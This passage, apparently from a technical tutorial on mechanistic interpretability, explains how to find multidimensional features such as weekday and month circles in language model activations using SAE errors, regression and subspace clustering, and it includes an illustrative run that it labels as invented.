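Tiblias and colleagues compared seven shapes on eight models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt described three people, each with a date, for example ("Anna took a bus on the 16th of January"), and ended with a question about them. At the last token, dates fitted a circle best in seven of the models and a closely related ring in the eighth. Durations and frequencies fitted a line with logarithmic spacing in all eight, though Tiblias and colleagues caution that their labels were also logarithmically spaced.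 When they shuffled the duration labels as a control, $-\log S$ (higher is better) fell from 2.17 to 0.47 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

The best-fitting shape depended on the question. After the same sentences about dates, the last token's activations formed a circle for a question about who came first and separate clusters for a question about seasons. The date's own token comes before the question, so its activations can't depend on the question. A researcher who uses only the last token from a single task may therefore find a shape that reflects the task as much as the dates.

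In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, adding noise to two of the dimensions found this way lowered accuracy, while adding noise to random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This suggests the model relies on these dimensions, at least for these questions.

The method's main limit is that the researcher has to supply the family, the labels and the shape, so it can only confirm features that someone already suspects, such as one for weekdays. Several shapes also often score almost equally well, and Tiblias and colleagues needed many repetitions to separate them. With only two labels, every shape fits.

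### How much text a rare family needs

The earlier example corpus of 25 million tokens, in which each weekday name occurs 50 times per million, contains about 1,250 examples of each day. Whether that is enough depends on what the researcher already knows.

If the plane is known, the scatter of 0.65 radii means that the average of $n$ examples is typically off by $0.65/\sqrt{n}$ radii. About 42 examples of each weekday reduce this error to a tenth of a radius, and a million tokens would supply them. If the plane is unknown, the other features add noise in every dimension. In the earlier model with 60 equally strong features, the other 59 contribute $59/n$ times the weekday's own squared length to the average of $n$ examples. Reducing this to a tenth takes 590 examples of each weekday, or about 12 million tokens.

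For names that occur once per million tokens, collecting the same 590 examples takes a corpus of 590 million tokens, slightly more than the 500 million on which Bhalla and colleagues trained their SAEs. A plain text search can find the names first, so the model only has to process the excerpts around them, about 66,000 tokens for seven names and 16-token excerpts. Families based on neighbours or predictions still require running the model on the whole corpus.

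Dalili and Mahdavi prove that a number of examples proportional to $d_i^2 \log d$ is enough to estimate a feature's subspace, where $d_i$ is the feature's dimension and $d$ the length of the activation. With their constants, finding a plane in 4,096 dimensions to within a tenth of the radius, with 95% confidence, would take about 615,000 examples. The theorem is no guide to practice because it assumes activations that contain a single feature and no noise, where any two points in different directions already determine the plane exactly.

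More text makes the averages more precise but doesn't change which features vary the most. If activations vary more with topic than with the day of the week, PCA on ten million weekday tokens will still put topic first.

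## Step two: subtracting what is already explained

Stronger variation, such as topic, must be removed from the activations before clustering can find the days of the week. The three ways to remove it leave very different vectors.

### Three ways to subtract

A researcher who has an SAE for the right layer can subtract its whole reconstruction. The remainder is the SAE error:

$$e(x) = x - \hat{x} = x - b - \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j .$$

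The SAE's reconstruction and its error add up exactly to the activation, however accurate the SAE is. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) relies on this to insert an SAE at each of the 26 layers of a Gemma model. Adding the error back leaves the residual stream unchanged.

Another option is to choose a group $G$ of latents and subtract all the others. This leaves the group's contribution plus the error:

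$$r_G(x) = x - b - \sum_{j \notin G} a_j(x)\, d_j = \sum_{j \in G} a_j(x)\, d_j + e(x) .$$

When Engels and colleagues plotted the weekday circle from a cluster of latents, they kept only the sum over $G$ and dropped $e(x)$.

Regression needs no SAE. The researcher writes down known properties of the input as a list of numbers $g$, for example a one for the weekday that occurs and zeros for the other six. Least squares then gives the matrix $B$ and the vector $c$ that best predict the activations, and the researcher subtracts the prediction:

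$$u(x) = x - B g - c .$$

Centring within carrier sentences is a regression of this type, with the identity of the sentence as the known property.

### What is left of a circle

Subtracting the whole SAE reconstruction removes any feature the SAE rebuilds well, along with the unwanted ones. The remaining error holds only what the SAE missed or distorted, so it is a poor place to look for the weekday circle, which SAEs are known to learn.

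We can calculate the loss for an idealised circle. Suppose a feature evenly fills a circle of radius one, 12 latents cover it with decoder directions 30 degrees apart, and only the nearest latent is active at any point. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained small SAEs on points from a circle, and the latents tiled it roughly like this.

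A point at an angle $\varphi$ from the nearest latent is best rebuilt with strength $\cos\varphi$, which leaves an error of length $|\sin\varphi|$. As $\varphi$ is never more than 15 degrees, the error is at most $\sin 15° \approx 0.26$ of the radius. With $n$ latents, the average share of the feature's variance left in the error is

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{n}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{n} ,$$

or about 2.3% for 12 latents. Eight latents leave 5.0% and 24 leave 0.6%, so doubling the number cuts the remnant to roughly a quarter or less.

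The remnant still lies in the plane of the circle, but it is no longer a circle. For each latent, the error is a short straight segment through the centre, at right angles to the latent's direction. Latents on opposite sides of the circle produce segments on the same line, so the 12 segments form a star of six lines. (If each latent could only be on or off at a fixed strength, the pieces would be 12 short, slightly curved arcs of almost the same size.)

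The star does not preserve the feature's geometry. Two points on nearly opposite sides of the circle can leave exactly the same error. Where the active latent changes, two almost identical activations leave errors half a radius apart, because different latents were subtracted from them. A subspace clustering algorithm might well find six lines instead of one plane.

A different SAE would leave a different shape in its error. Dalili and Mahdavi analyse an SAE whose perpendicular latents span the plane and can have negative strengths, and whose training penalises the sum of the absolute strengths. The penalty makes every active latent too weak by the same amount $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is a tenth of the radius, their formula turns the circle into the outline of a small square, with 87% of the points at its four corners. The square holds about 1.9% of the variance, nearly as much as the star.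 The shape of a cluster in the SAE error may therefore reflect the SAE more than the model.

Noise would probably hide either shape. The star's error is typically 0.15 radii long. Gupta and colleagues measured a scatter of 0.65 radii. Even if the SAE explained four fifths of that scatter's variance, 0.29 radii would remain, about twice the length of the star's error, and the segments would blur into one blob around the centre. Noise also changes which latent is active near the boundaries, and each change moves the error by about half a radius.

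Subtraction could remove even more of the weekday structure than of an evenly filled circle, because the weekdays sit in seven clumps. Seven latents, each pointing at one day, could remove the whole arrangement and leave only the scatter within the clumps. Real SAEs may not divide the feature this way, though, because the weekday figure is a cone whose radius varies, and Michaud and colleagues found that their toy SAEs did not tile shapes with varying radius.

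*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) gives some evidence from an image classifier that SAE errors are hard to group. It predicts when the classifier is wrong from the distance between an image's error and those of other images in the same class. It compares an SAE with PCA, which subtracts the same set of directions from every image. The SAE left slightly less variance unexplained (26.2% against 27.8%), but its errors predicted wrong classifications less well, ranking them above right ones in 73% of pairs, against 77% for PCA. The paper attributes this to the SAE subtracting a different set of directions from each image, so that errors within a class have no common coordinate system. The handover between latents in the circle example is a small case of this. However, the scores measure failure prediction, so they support the explanation only indirectly.

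### When subtraction helps

Subtraction makes a feature easier to find only if the SAE explains that feature less well than the rest of the activation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, with the largest principal component excluded, standard SAEs left unexplained 14% of the activations' remaining variance in GPT-2, 21% in Gemma-2-9B and 25% in Llama-3.1-8B.

Take a fifth as a round number and return to the model with 60 equally strong features, each of length one. The 59 features other than the weekday then leave errors with a total squared length of 11.8. In the conditioned version, where only ten features vary, the nine others leave 1.8. The weekday's share of the squared length is as follows:

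| Vector to be clustered | 60 features vary | 10 features vary |
|---|---|---|
| Activation, nothing subtracted | 1.7% | 10% |
| SAE error, weekday missed entirely | 7.8% | 36% |
| SAE error, weekday tiled by 12 latents | 0.19% | 1.2% |
| Everything subtracted except the weekday latents | 7.8% | 36% |

Subtracting the SAE's reconstruction helps a lot when the SAE missed the feature, especially after conditioning, but when the SAE has tiled the feature, the result is about nine times worse than without subtraction.

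Keeping the weekday latents avoids this loss. In the circle example, the 12 latents approximate the circle, and adding the error restores it exactly. But the researcher needs to know which latents belong to the group, and finding them is the aim of the latent route. If the group contains only half of the 12 latents, half of the circle remains and the other half shrinks to a piece of the star.

Groups are likely to be incomplete in practice. Bhalla and colleagues rebuilt features such as days and colours in Llama-3.1-8B by adding latents one at a time, and the fit kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions each feature occupies. Their SAEs spread a feature over many overlapping latents, so leaving any of them out of $G$ loses part of the feature.

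They also found a way to rely less on having every latent. Using only the top three latents for days and the top three for colours, they compared the sum of each set's contributions with a projection of the whole activation onto the space spanned by that set's decoder directions. The projection showed the shape more faithfully. It uses the latents only to locate the subspace, and the positions within it come from the activation, so errors in the latents' strengths don't affect them.

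In the example with 60 features, projecting $r_G$ onto the weekday plane would reduce the squared length of the other features' errors from 11.8 to about 0.006, if those errors point evenly in all 4,096 dimensions. The plane would then have almost no noise, but the latents already define it, so there would be nothing left to discover by clustering. Keeping a group is more useful for checking whether the latents have captured the whole feature, since any dimension the SAE missed will be in the error.

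### What SAE error contains

Whether the error is worth clustering depends on how much of it consists of missed features. Engels, Smith and Tegmark published the first detailed study of this question in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They collected about 247,000 activations from each of three models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B) and tested whether a linear function of the activation could predict the SAE error.

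On activations held out from the fit, the linear function predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vector, depending on the SAE. A separate regression predicted between 70% and 95% of the variance of the error vector's squared length. Large and small SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens.

To explain this, Engels, Smith and Tegmark divide the error into three parts:

$$e(x) = \text{missing features} + \text{dense part} + \text{introduced error} .$$

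The missing features are sparse ones that the SAE has not learned. The dense part is anything in the activation that does not fit in a low-dimensional subspace, such as Gaussian noise. The introduced error arises when the SAE gets the directions or strengths of learned features wrong. If the missing features are roughly perpendicular to the learned ones, a fixed linear map can extract them from the activation, but it cannot extract most of the introduced error because the SAE is nonlinear.

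The circle example fits this account. A linear function of the position on the circle can predict only about 2% of the star's variance, but all of the variance of a circle that was missed completely. So the remains of tiled features should end up mainly in the nonlinear part of the error, and missed features mainly in the linear part. This suggests clustering the linear prediction of the error instead of the error itself. The prediction is a fixed linear function of the activation, so it doesn't jump where one latent takes over from another.

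Uniform shrinkage in the reconstructions does not by itself explain why the SAE error is predictable. If an SAE reproduced every activation in the right direction but at 90% of its length, the error would be a copy of the activation at a tenth of the size, and the weekday circle would keep its shape with 1% of its variance. The linear prediction of the error would then point in the same direction as the activation, but the cosine between them was only about 0.5. Reconstructions from Gemma Scope, the public collection of SAEs for the Gemma models, are about 10% shorter than the activations, but missing features alone could account for this. Omitting a component that is perpendicular to the rest and holds a fifth of the squared length makes a vector 11% shorter.

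As SAEs grow, it is mainly the linear part of the error that shrinks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, gives the fitted curve for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B: with $w$ latents, the unexplained share of the variance is

$$0.186 + 2.708\, w^{-0.317} .$$

An SAE with 16,384 latents leaves 31% unexplained, and one with a million leaves 22%. In the middle layers, the nonlinear part of this remainder stayed roughly constant across SAE sizes when the number of active latents was fixed. A larger SAE therefore leaves fewer missed features to find, but about as much of the nonlinear part, which is the least useful for clustering. The curve levels off at 18.6%, but this figure is extrapolated beyond the SAEs that anyone measured and, according to the survey, should not be treated as a proven minimum.

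Engels, Smith and Tegmark also trained new SAEs on the two parts of the error. The new SAEs left 54% of the variance unexplained in the linear part and 59% in the nonlinear part, and the latents for the linear part were about five percentage points more interpretable. Both differences are in the expected direction but small. The variance left unexplained even in the linear part could equally contain multidimensional features or dense, uninterpretable noise.

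Their three-way division is uncertain. It worked on artificial data made from an SAE's own reconstructions, where the estimated sizes of the dense and introduced parts closely tracked the noise they had added. On sums of random vectors, it gave the wrong pattern even without noise. The survey adds that the abstract's claim that about half of the error vector is predictable averages over coordinates with different variances, so this is not necessarily half of the total variance.

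There is better evidence that the dense part is real. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* took the latents that are active on a large share of tokens in layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace they span from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer such latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect. A researcher could remove the dense subspace before clustering, but might also remove any feature that lies partly inside it.

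How much an SAE leaves unexplained depends on the text as well as the SAE's size. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) repeated the analysis on clinical text with Gemma-2-9B. SAEs trained on clinical text left a smaller error than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs, and less of that error was linearly predictable. The error of a general-purpose SAE on specialised text should therefore be the most promising place to look for missed features. The improvement from specialised training suggests that many of these features are ordinary enough for an SAE to learn.

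This is the idea behind boosting, in which a second SAE learns to predict the error of the first. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) repeats the step to build a chain of SAEs, while *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) uses a single extra SAE to add features of a particular domain. This extra SAE predicts the error from the full activation, so it can use everything in the activation to detect a missed feature. Boosting is the obvious alternative to clustering the error, but it has a weakness. Each new latent still has only one direction, so the new SAE may split a missed circle into another set of tiles.

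SAEs are likely to miss mostly rare features, because they tend to learn common ones first. Tiling could make this worse. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues, an SAE with 100 million latents represented only 3 million features, because one common feature could absorb latents almost without limit. They do not know whether real SAEs behave this way. If real SAEs do, the error contains many more missed features than we would expect from the number of latents.

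It is also unclear how much of the error the model uses. Engels, Smith and Tegmark found that both parts of the error mattered to the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size. *ScopeSAE* (2026), which proposes an SAE that mainly retains components relevant to prediction, reports that most of the error was perpendicular to the direction in which the prediction is most sensitive. Adding back the small parallel part lowered the model's prediction loss by 0.111. The two results need not conflict, because they come from different SAE designs, but a cluster found in the kind of error *ScopeSAE* describes could easily have no effect on the output.

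### Explanation via regression

Regression works better when the researcher already knows the main things that vary. Engels and colleagues used this method, which they call "explanation via regression", to study Mistral 7B on the weekday questions, such as what day comes two days after Monday.

The researchers had already found that the model represents the start day as a circle on that day's token. They next wanted to know how it represents the answer. Swapping activations between prompts showed that the model copies information about the start day and the duration to the last token and computes the answer there in the later layers. But the top two principal components at those layers showed no obvious circle or line for the answer day.

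The researchers fitted a regression to predict the last token's activation at layer 25 from the start day and the duration. The inputs were 14 yes-or-no variables, one for each start day and one for each duration from one to seven days. They subtracted the prediction from the activation and ran PCA on what was left. The top two components now showed a very clear circle, with the answer days in order around it.

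The regression worked so well because the 49 questions form a complete grid. Write the activation for start day $\alpha$ and duration $\beta$ as

$$x_{\alpha\beta} = m + A_\alpha + B_\beta + C_{\alpha+\beta} + \varepsilon_{\alpha\beta} ,$$

where $m$ is the overall mean, $A$ depends on the start day, $B$ on the duration and $C$ on the answer, with $\alpha+\beta$ counted around the week. Each of $A$, $B$ and $C$ averages to zero. On a complete grid, the regression amounts to subtracting averages:

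$$u_{\alpha\beta} = x_{\alpha\beta} - \bar{x}_{\alpha\cdot} - \bar{x}_{\cdot\beta} + \bar{x} .$$

Here $\bar{x}_{\alpha\cdot}$ is the average over all durations for one start day, $\bar{x}_{\cdot\beta}$ is the average over all start days for one duration, and $\bar{x}$ is the average of all 49 activations. For any start day, the seven durations lead to each answer exactly once, so $C$ cancels out of $\bar{x}_{\alpha\cdot}$, and it cancels out of $\bar{x}_{\cdot\beta}$ for the same reason. The subtraction removes $A$ and $B$ completely and leaves $C$ unchanged.

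With an incomplete grid, the regression would also have removed part of the answer. If the durations had run only from one to three days, the start day would have predicted the answer fairly well, and the regression would have removed 56% of the variance of the answer circle.

The circle is unlikely to be an artefact of the subtraction. The regression uses 13 of the 49 degrees of freedom, and differences between answer days account for six of the remaining 36. In pure noise, the answer would therefore explain about a sixth of the remaining variance, and nothing would put the days in order. The plot colours the points by the correct answer, although Mistral 7B gets only 31 of the 49 questions right. In 13 of its 18 mistakes, it names the day just before the correct one, as one might expect if neighbouring answers lie close together.

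The procedure can be repeated. After each regression, Engels and colleagues plotted the remainder as a seven-by-seven grid of squares, using the top three principal components as the red, green and blue values. Stripes along the rows or columns meant that something about the start day or duration was still unexplained, while diagonal stripes suggested that the remainder depended on the answer. They then added a variable for the pattern, such as the position on a circle or a marker for "tomorrow", and ran the regression again. Between layers 17 and 29, a circle for the answer emerged and explained a growing share of the variance.

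The researchers applied the same regression to attention heads, the components that copy information between tokens. For one important head in layer 18, the start day and duration explained 95% of the variance of the output, and adding the answer raised this only to 96%. For a head in layer 28, adding the answer raised the variance explained from 39% to 73%, but the answer was already present at the last token by that layer. They therefore concluded that the attention heads copy the start day and duration, and that the feed-forward parts of the layers compute the answer. They also suggested that the model may compute it with trigonometry, though a circle in the activations doesn't establish this.

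To use this method, the researchers had to know both inputs, choose the token and layer, build a balanced set of questions, and suspect that the answer would be represented there. They already had the answer in mind as a variable, so they discovered only its circular arrangement, which they did not have to assume.

Ordinary text has no such grid of questions. A researcher could regress weekday activations on position, document type and the preceding word, but each of these partly predicts the day. For example, a weekday that follows "Black" is usually Friday. The regression would therefore remove some of the weekday circle along with the context, and unlike with the grid, the researcher couldn't tell from the design how much.

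## Step three: grouping the prepared vectors into subspaces

Clustering is only necessary when different vectors belong to different subspaces. If every token is a weekday name, PCA is enough to find the one plane, as it was for the templates. A broader sample, such as all words for dates, could contain one plane for weekdays, another for months and others nobody has thought of. Two main algorithms can separate them. Below, $z_1, \dots, z_N$ are the vectors left after conditioning and subtraction.

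### K-subspaces

The inputs to k-subspaces are the vectors, the number of groups $K$ and a dimension $d_k$ for each group. The algorithm tries to minimise

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{i \in C_k} \bigl\lVert (I - U_k U_k^\top)(z_i - m_k) \bigr\rVert^2 .$$

Here $C_k$ is the set of vectors in group $k$, $m_k$ is the group's centre, and the $d_k$ columns of $U_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span its subspace. The formula adds up the squared perpendicular distances from the vectors to the subspaces of their groups. The procedure is:

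1. Choose $K$ subspaces at random.
2. Assign each vector to the subspace with the smallest perpendicular distance.
3. Refit each subspace by PCA. The new centre is the group's mean, and the new directions are its top $d_k$ principal components.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no vector changes group.

Many versions leave out the centre, so every subspace passes through the origin. *Sketched Subspace Clustering* (2017) includes it. For the weekday cone, including a centre lets a plane contain the ring, while a subspace through the origin needs a third dimension for the axis.

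Neither the assignment nor the refit can increase the total, so the procedure always stops, but often at a poor solution. Lipor, Hong and colleagues (2017) note in *Subspace Clustering using Ensembles of K-Subspaces* that even approximating the best solution to within a constant factor is NP-hard in the worst case. The usual remedy is to run the procedure from many random starts and keep the result with the lowest total. Lipor and colleagues instead count how often each pair of vectors lands in the same group across runs, then group the vectors using those counts. On 400 noise-free points from four subspaces, their method misclassified 61% of the points with one run, 25% with five and none with fifty.

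K-subspaces is fairly robust to noise that is equal in all directions, because such noise adds about the same amount to a vector's distance from every subspace of the same dimension. Leftover topic features are more harmful because they are concentrated in a few directions, so tilting a plane towards a topic can often lower the total more than tilting it towards the weekdays. Vectors near the intersection of two subspaces fit both, so small amounts of noise determine their group.

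### Sparse subspace clustering

Sparse subspace clustering is the algorithm of Elhamifar and Vidal that writes each point as a combination of the others. With noisy data an exact combination would have to reproduce the noise as well, so the algorithm accepts some error and solves

$$\min_{c_i}\; \sum_{j \neq i} |c_{ij}| + \frac{\lambda}{2} \Bigl\lVert z_i - \sum_{j \neq i} c_{ij} z_j \Bigr\rVert^2$$

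for each vector. The first term is the same as in the noise-free version, and $\lambda$ sets the price of an inaccurate reconstruction. If $\lambda$ is too low, some vectors get no coefficients at all. If it is too high, the coefficients fit the noise.

The coefficients then link the vectors into a graph, which spectral clustering divides into $K$ groups. It builds a matrix from the links, called the normalised Laplacian, and computes the $K$ eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. These eigenvectors give each vector $K$ coordinates, which are similar for strongly linked vectors, and k-means then groups the vectors by their coordinates.

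The researcher has to choose $\lambda$ and $K$, but running PCA on each finished group gives its dimension. Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023) used this sequence on the hidden activations of image classifiers in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*. They clustered the activations, estimated each group's dimension and took that many principal components as a "concept". The clustering gave each activation one label, but they used the labels only to find the subspaces, then wrote every activation as a sum of parts from all the concepts. This is also the sensible way to use the labels on a language model.

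Sparse subspace clustering can separate intersecting subspaces if few points lie near the intersection. For subspaces that don't pass through the origin, Elhamifar and Vidal require each vector's coefficients to sum to one. Without this condition, the parallel lines $x = -1$ and $x = 1$ would be indistinguishable, because each line, together with the origin, spans the whole plane.

Both algorithms look for flat subspaces, but these can contain curved features. In the model of Bhalla and colleagues, each curved feature lies inside a flat subspace that may have more dimensions than the feature. A ring needs two dimensions, and the bowl of colours needs three although its surface has only two. Either algorithm can find the subspace, but not the shape of the feature inside it. *Beyond Linear Subspace Clustering* reviews algorithms that cluster curved surfaces directly.

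Leader clustering and recursive k-means take less compute, but they group vectors around representative points instead of fitting planes. The mixture of factor analyzers, which Shafran and colleagues used for their regions, resembles k-subspaces but gives each vector a probability of belonging to each group.

### Settings, and signs that they are wrong

Scaling every vector to length one prevents a few long vectors from dominating the total. It keeps vectors in any subspace that passes through the origin, but moves them off a plane that doesn't. It also enlarges vectors that were nearly zero after subtraction, so a vector containing only noise counts as much as one that clearly represents a weekday. When the model includes centres, which allow subspaces to miss the origin, it is safer to leave the lengths unchanged and discard the shortest vectors.

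*Convergence and Recovery Guarantees of the K-Subspaces Method for Subspace Clustering* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) proposes an automatic rule for choosing each subspace's dimension. At each refit, the rule sorts the group's eigenvalues, which measure how much the vectors extend along each principal direction, from largest to smallest. It then keeps the directions before the largest gap between consecutive eigenvalues. This version doesn't subtract the group's mean, so it could easily go wrong on the weekday cone. If the ring has radius 1 and the axis component has length 2, the eigenvalues are 4 for the axis, 0.5 and 0.5 for the ring, and something small for the noise. The largest gap comes after the first eigenvalue, so the rule picks one dimension and loses the ring. Subtracting the group's mean first removes the axis component, and the rule then correctly picks two dimensions.

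The number of groups is harder to set. In noise-free data, the graph built by sparse subspace clustering should split into one piece per subspace, so counting the pieces would give the number. Elhamifar and Vidal found such estimates unreliable under noise and gave every algorithm in their comparison the true number. The total error can't be used to choose the number either, because adding groups can always lower it. *A Unifying Family of Data-Adaptive Partitioning Algorithms* (2024) includes a small example with data from two planes and a line, where k-subspaces with one plane too many did not recover the true groups, even with an ensemble of runs. Levinson ran k-subspaces with both 512 and 768 groups, and repeating the run with different numbers of groups is the simplest protection against a bad choice.

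Wrong settings tend to produce one of three faults:

| Fault | Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| One feature split in two | Two groups have nearly the same subspace but different members, such as winter months and summer months | $K$ too high, dimension too low, or too few links in the graph |
| Two features merged | Some members vary along two of the group's directions and the rest along the others | $K$ too low or dimension too high |
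| Only a token | Nearly all members are the same word, in a blob around the centre | $K$ too high, or word identity stronger than the feature |

Sparse subspace clustering can split a feature into separate groups, even without noise. Elhamifar and Vidal cite a proof that points from a two- or three-dimensional subspace form a single connected piece, but with four or more dimensions an unusual arrangement of points can break it up. To check whether two groups came from such a split, the researcher can fit one subspace to both. If the error hardly rises, the groups probably belong together, although Elhamifar and Vidal warn that such merging is sensitive to the chosen dimension and similarity threshold.

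A merger is harder to notice because the error may be very low. For example, a four-dimensional subspace can contain both the weekday plane and the month plane exactly. Unequal dimensions cause a similar problem in k-subspaces, because a higher-dimensional subspace is closer to almost every vector, so the algorithm assigns it vectors that don't belong there.

Single-token groups are a particular risk when k-subspaces includes centres, because it can lower the total just by putting a centre on each common word, much as k-means would. The plane of such a group describes how that word's contexts vary.

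### Memory and computing time

A full similarity matrix has one entry for every pair of vectors, so its size grows with the square of their number. At four bytes an entry:

| Vectors | Number | Full matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from general text | 1,000,000 | 4 TB |
| Conditioned activations | 20,000 | 1.6 GB |
| SAE latents | 65,536 | 17 GB |

The million activations themselves take up only 16 GB if each has 4,096 numbers. K-subspaces never compares vectors with one another and therefore doesn't need the matrix. Its cost per round grows in proportion to the number of vectors. (The ensemble version does compare pairs, which brings the problem back.)

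There are two ways to reduce the computation in sparse subspace clustering. One, from You, Robinson and Vidal (2015), *Scalable Sparse Subspace Clustering by Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, is to choose the coefficients greedily. For each vector, the algorithm picks the other vector with the largest inner product, subtracts the best fit, picks another to match what remains, and stops after $s$ picks. With $s = 10$, a million activations need at most ten million coefficients, or 80 MB if each is stored with a four-byte index. On 6,000 images of handwritten digits, the greedy version took 13 minutes and grouped 91% correctly, while the original took almost four hours and grouped 86% correctly. The greedy version still has to compare every vector with every other, which for a million vectors takes about $10^{12}$ inner products per round of picks.

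Chen, Li and You (2020), in *Stochastic Sparse Subspace Clustering*, run the greedy search on several random samples of the data and average the coefficients. With 15 samples, the million activations need up to 1.2 GB. If each sample contains a tenth of the data, the method takes one and a half times as much work as a single greedy search over all the data, but the samples can be processed in parallel, each using little memory.

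The averaging also adds links, which reduces splitting. On 70,000 images of digits, the sampled version grouped 96% correctly and the plain greedy version 82%. In both, about 30% of the total coefficient weight linked images of different digits, so the improvement probably came from better connections within each digit. Four older methods in the comparison ran out of memory at 64 GB.

These figures are a reason to condition first. At 20,000 vectors, even the full matrix fits in a laptop's memory, so one can choose whichever algorithm gives better groups.

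### Whether prepared activations meet the recovery conditions

Sparse subspace clustering comes with proofs that it works under certain conditions, and the weekday example shows how close prepared activations come to them. Wang and Xu (2013), in *Noisy Sparse Subspace Clustering*, give conditions under which every nonzero coefficient links two points from the same subspace. These depend on three quantities, for points whose noise-free part has length one:

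- The inradius $r$ measures how well the points cover their subspace. It is the radius of the largest ball that fits inside the shape spanned by the points and their negatives. Seven weekdays and their negatives form a regular 14-sided polygon, so $r = \cos(\pi/14) \approx 0.97$.
- The incoherence $\mu$ measures how far points from other subspaces extend along certain directions in this one. It is zero if the subspaces are perpendicular.
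- The noise level $\delta$ is the greatest length of the noise on any point.

Without noise, $\mu < r$ is enough, and planes in a space of 4,096 dimensions should satisfy this easily. With arbitrary noise, a sufficient condition is

$$\delta \le \frac{r(r - \mu)}{2 + 7r} ,$$

taking the smallest $r$ and the largest $\mu$ over all the subspaces. Even with $\mu = 0$, the weekdays could tolerate noise of only 0.11 times their own length. If the noise is random and points evenly in all directions, the limit is higher. For 20,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the corresponding theorem allows about 0.52.

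In the earlier model, the weekday part made up 36% of the squared length after the best preparation, so the noise was 1.3 times as long as the weekday part. The weekday part would need nearly 80% of the squared length to meet the condition for random noise, and 99% to meet the condition for arbitrary noise. The 99% requirement is arguably the relevant one, because leftover features are not random noise. For example, two activations from sports reports have similar leftover features, so the algorithm can use one activation to reconstruct the other.

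So the proofs do not cover these data, but the algorithm may still work. The conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, and they require every coefficient to be right. The digits were mostly grouped correctly even with about a third of the weight in the wrong place. Some of the theory is also known to be loose. *Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Subspace Clustering with Missing Entries* (2018) calls a standard lower bound on $r$ overly pessimistic at realistic sizes, although computing $r$ directly, as here, avoids that bound. The guarantee of Wang, Liu and colleagues for k-subspaces does not help either, because it assumes noise-free points and a starting assignment already close to the truth.

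### An illustrative run on 20,000 date tokens

The following run is an illustration, and all of its data and results are invented.

A researcher collects 20,000 activations from layer 8 of Mistral 7B. They include 1,000 for each weekday, 500 for each month, 1,000 for each season, and 1,000 each for "yesterday", "today" and "tomorrow". The words appear in ordinary text, and "May" and "March" count only where they are part of a date.

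The researcher has an SAE for this layer. To avoid subtracting the features of interest, the researcher keeps the SAE error and the 150 latents that are active at least ten times as often on the date words as on other text, and subtracts the contributions of all other latents. This rule doesn't require knowing which of the 150 belong together, but it also keeps latents for anything else that often accompanies dates, such as news reports. The researcher then subtracts the overall mean and reduces the vectors to their top 500 principal components, as Chen et al. and You et al. did with the digits. The resulting vectors take up 40 MB.

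Next comes k-subspaces with centres, six groups and two dimensions per group. The researcher leaves the lengths of the vectors unchanged, starts the algorithm 100 times and keeps the run with the lowest total:

| Group | Members | Size | Variance explained by the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All seven weekdays | 7,000 | 41% |
| 2 | October to March, some "winter" | 3,100 | 38% |
| 3 | April, June to September | 2,500 | 36% |
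| 4 | "May" | 500 | 12% |
| 5 | The four seasons | 3,900 | 44% |
| 6 | "Yesterday", "today", "tomorrow" | 3,000 | 47% |

Groups 2 and 3 look like one feature split in two. The principal angles between their planes are only 9 and 14 degrees, and fitting one plane to both groups raises the squared error by just 2%, so the researcher merges them. Group 4 contains only activations for the token "May", and its plane explains little of their variance. The average "May" activation lies close to the merged plane, between April and June, so the researcher groups "May" with the other months.

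Group 6 has the highest figure in the table but is the least informative, because the averages of three words always lie in a plane, whatever the model represents. The seasons are only slightly more informative, since the best plane must hold at least two thirds of the variance between four averages. With seven weekdays or twelve months, the best plane could hold a much smaller share.

The researcher repeats the run with four groups. The months now form one group without any merging, and the weekday plane moves by only 3 degrees. Greedy sparse subspace clustering puts 6,600 of the same 7,000 weekday vectors in one group. K-means would probably have separated the weekdays from the months too, because their averages differ, but it would not have produced a plane for either. The researcher now has two good candidates, the weekday plane and the month plane, and a doubtful third for the seasons.

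## Testing whether a cluster is one multidimensional feature

The weekday and month planes from the invented run are only candidate features. K-subspaces returns as many groups as the researcher asks for, and PCA finds a best-fitting plane for any group, even one made of noise. Before calling the weekday plane a feature, the researcher has to check that the procedure didn't create the shape, that the plane's two dimensions form one feature rather than two, and that the model uses them.

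### Two indices of irreducibility

Engels and colleagues measure how close a candidate comes to each of the two conditions for reducibility. Let $f$ be the position within the candidate's subspace on the tokens where the candidate is active, and let a rotation split $f$ into two parts, $a$ and $b$. The separability index is

$$S(f) = \min_{\text{rotations}} I(a;b), \qquad I(a;b) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)} .$$

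The mutual information $I(a;b)$ is the number of bits you learn about one part from knowing the other. If some rotation makes the parts independent, the index is zero.

A rotation in two dimensions is a single angle, so Engels and colleagues try 1,000 angles. They centre the points, rescale them so the coordinates have an average variance of one, clip them to a square six units wide, and count them in a 40-by-40 grid. They calculate the mutual information from the counts at each angle and keep the smallest value.

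The $\varepsilon$-mixture index covers the other condition, that the parts never occur together:

$$M_\varepsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\Bigl( |v\cdot f + c| < \varepsilon \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(v\cdot f + c)^2\bigr]} \Bigr) .$$

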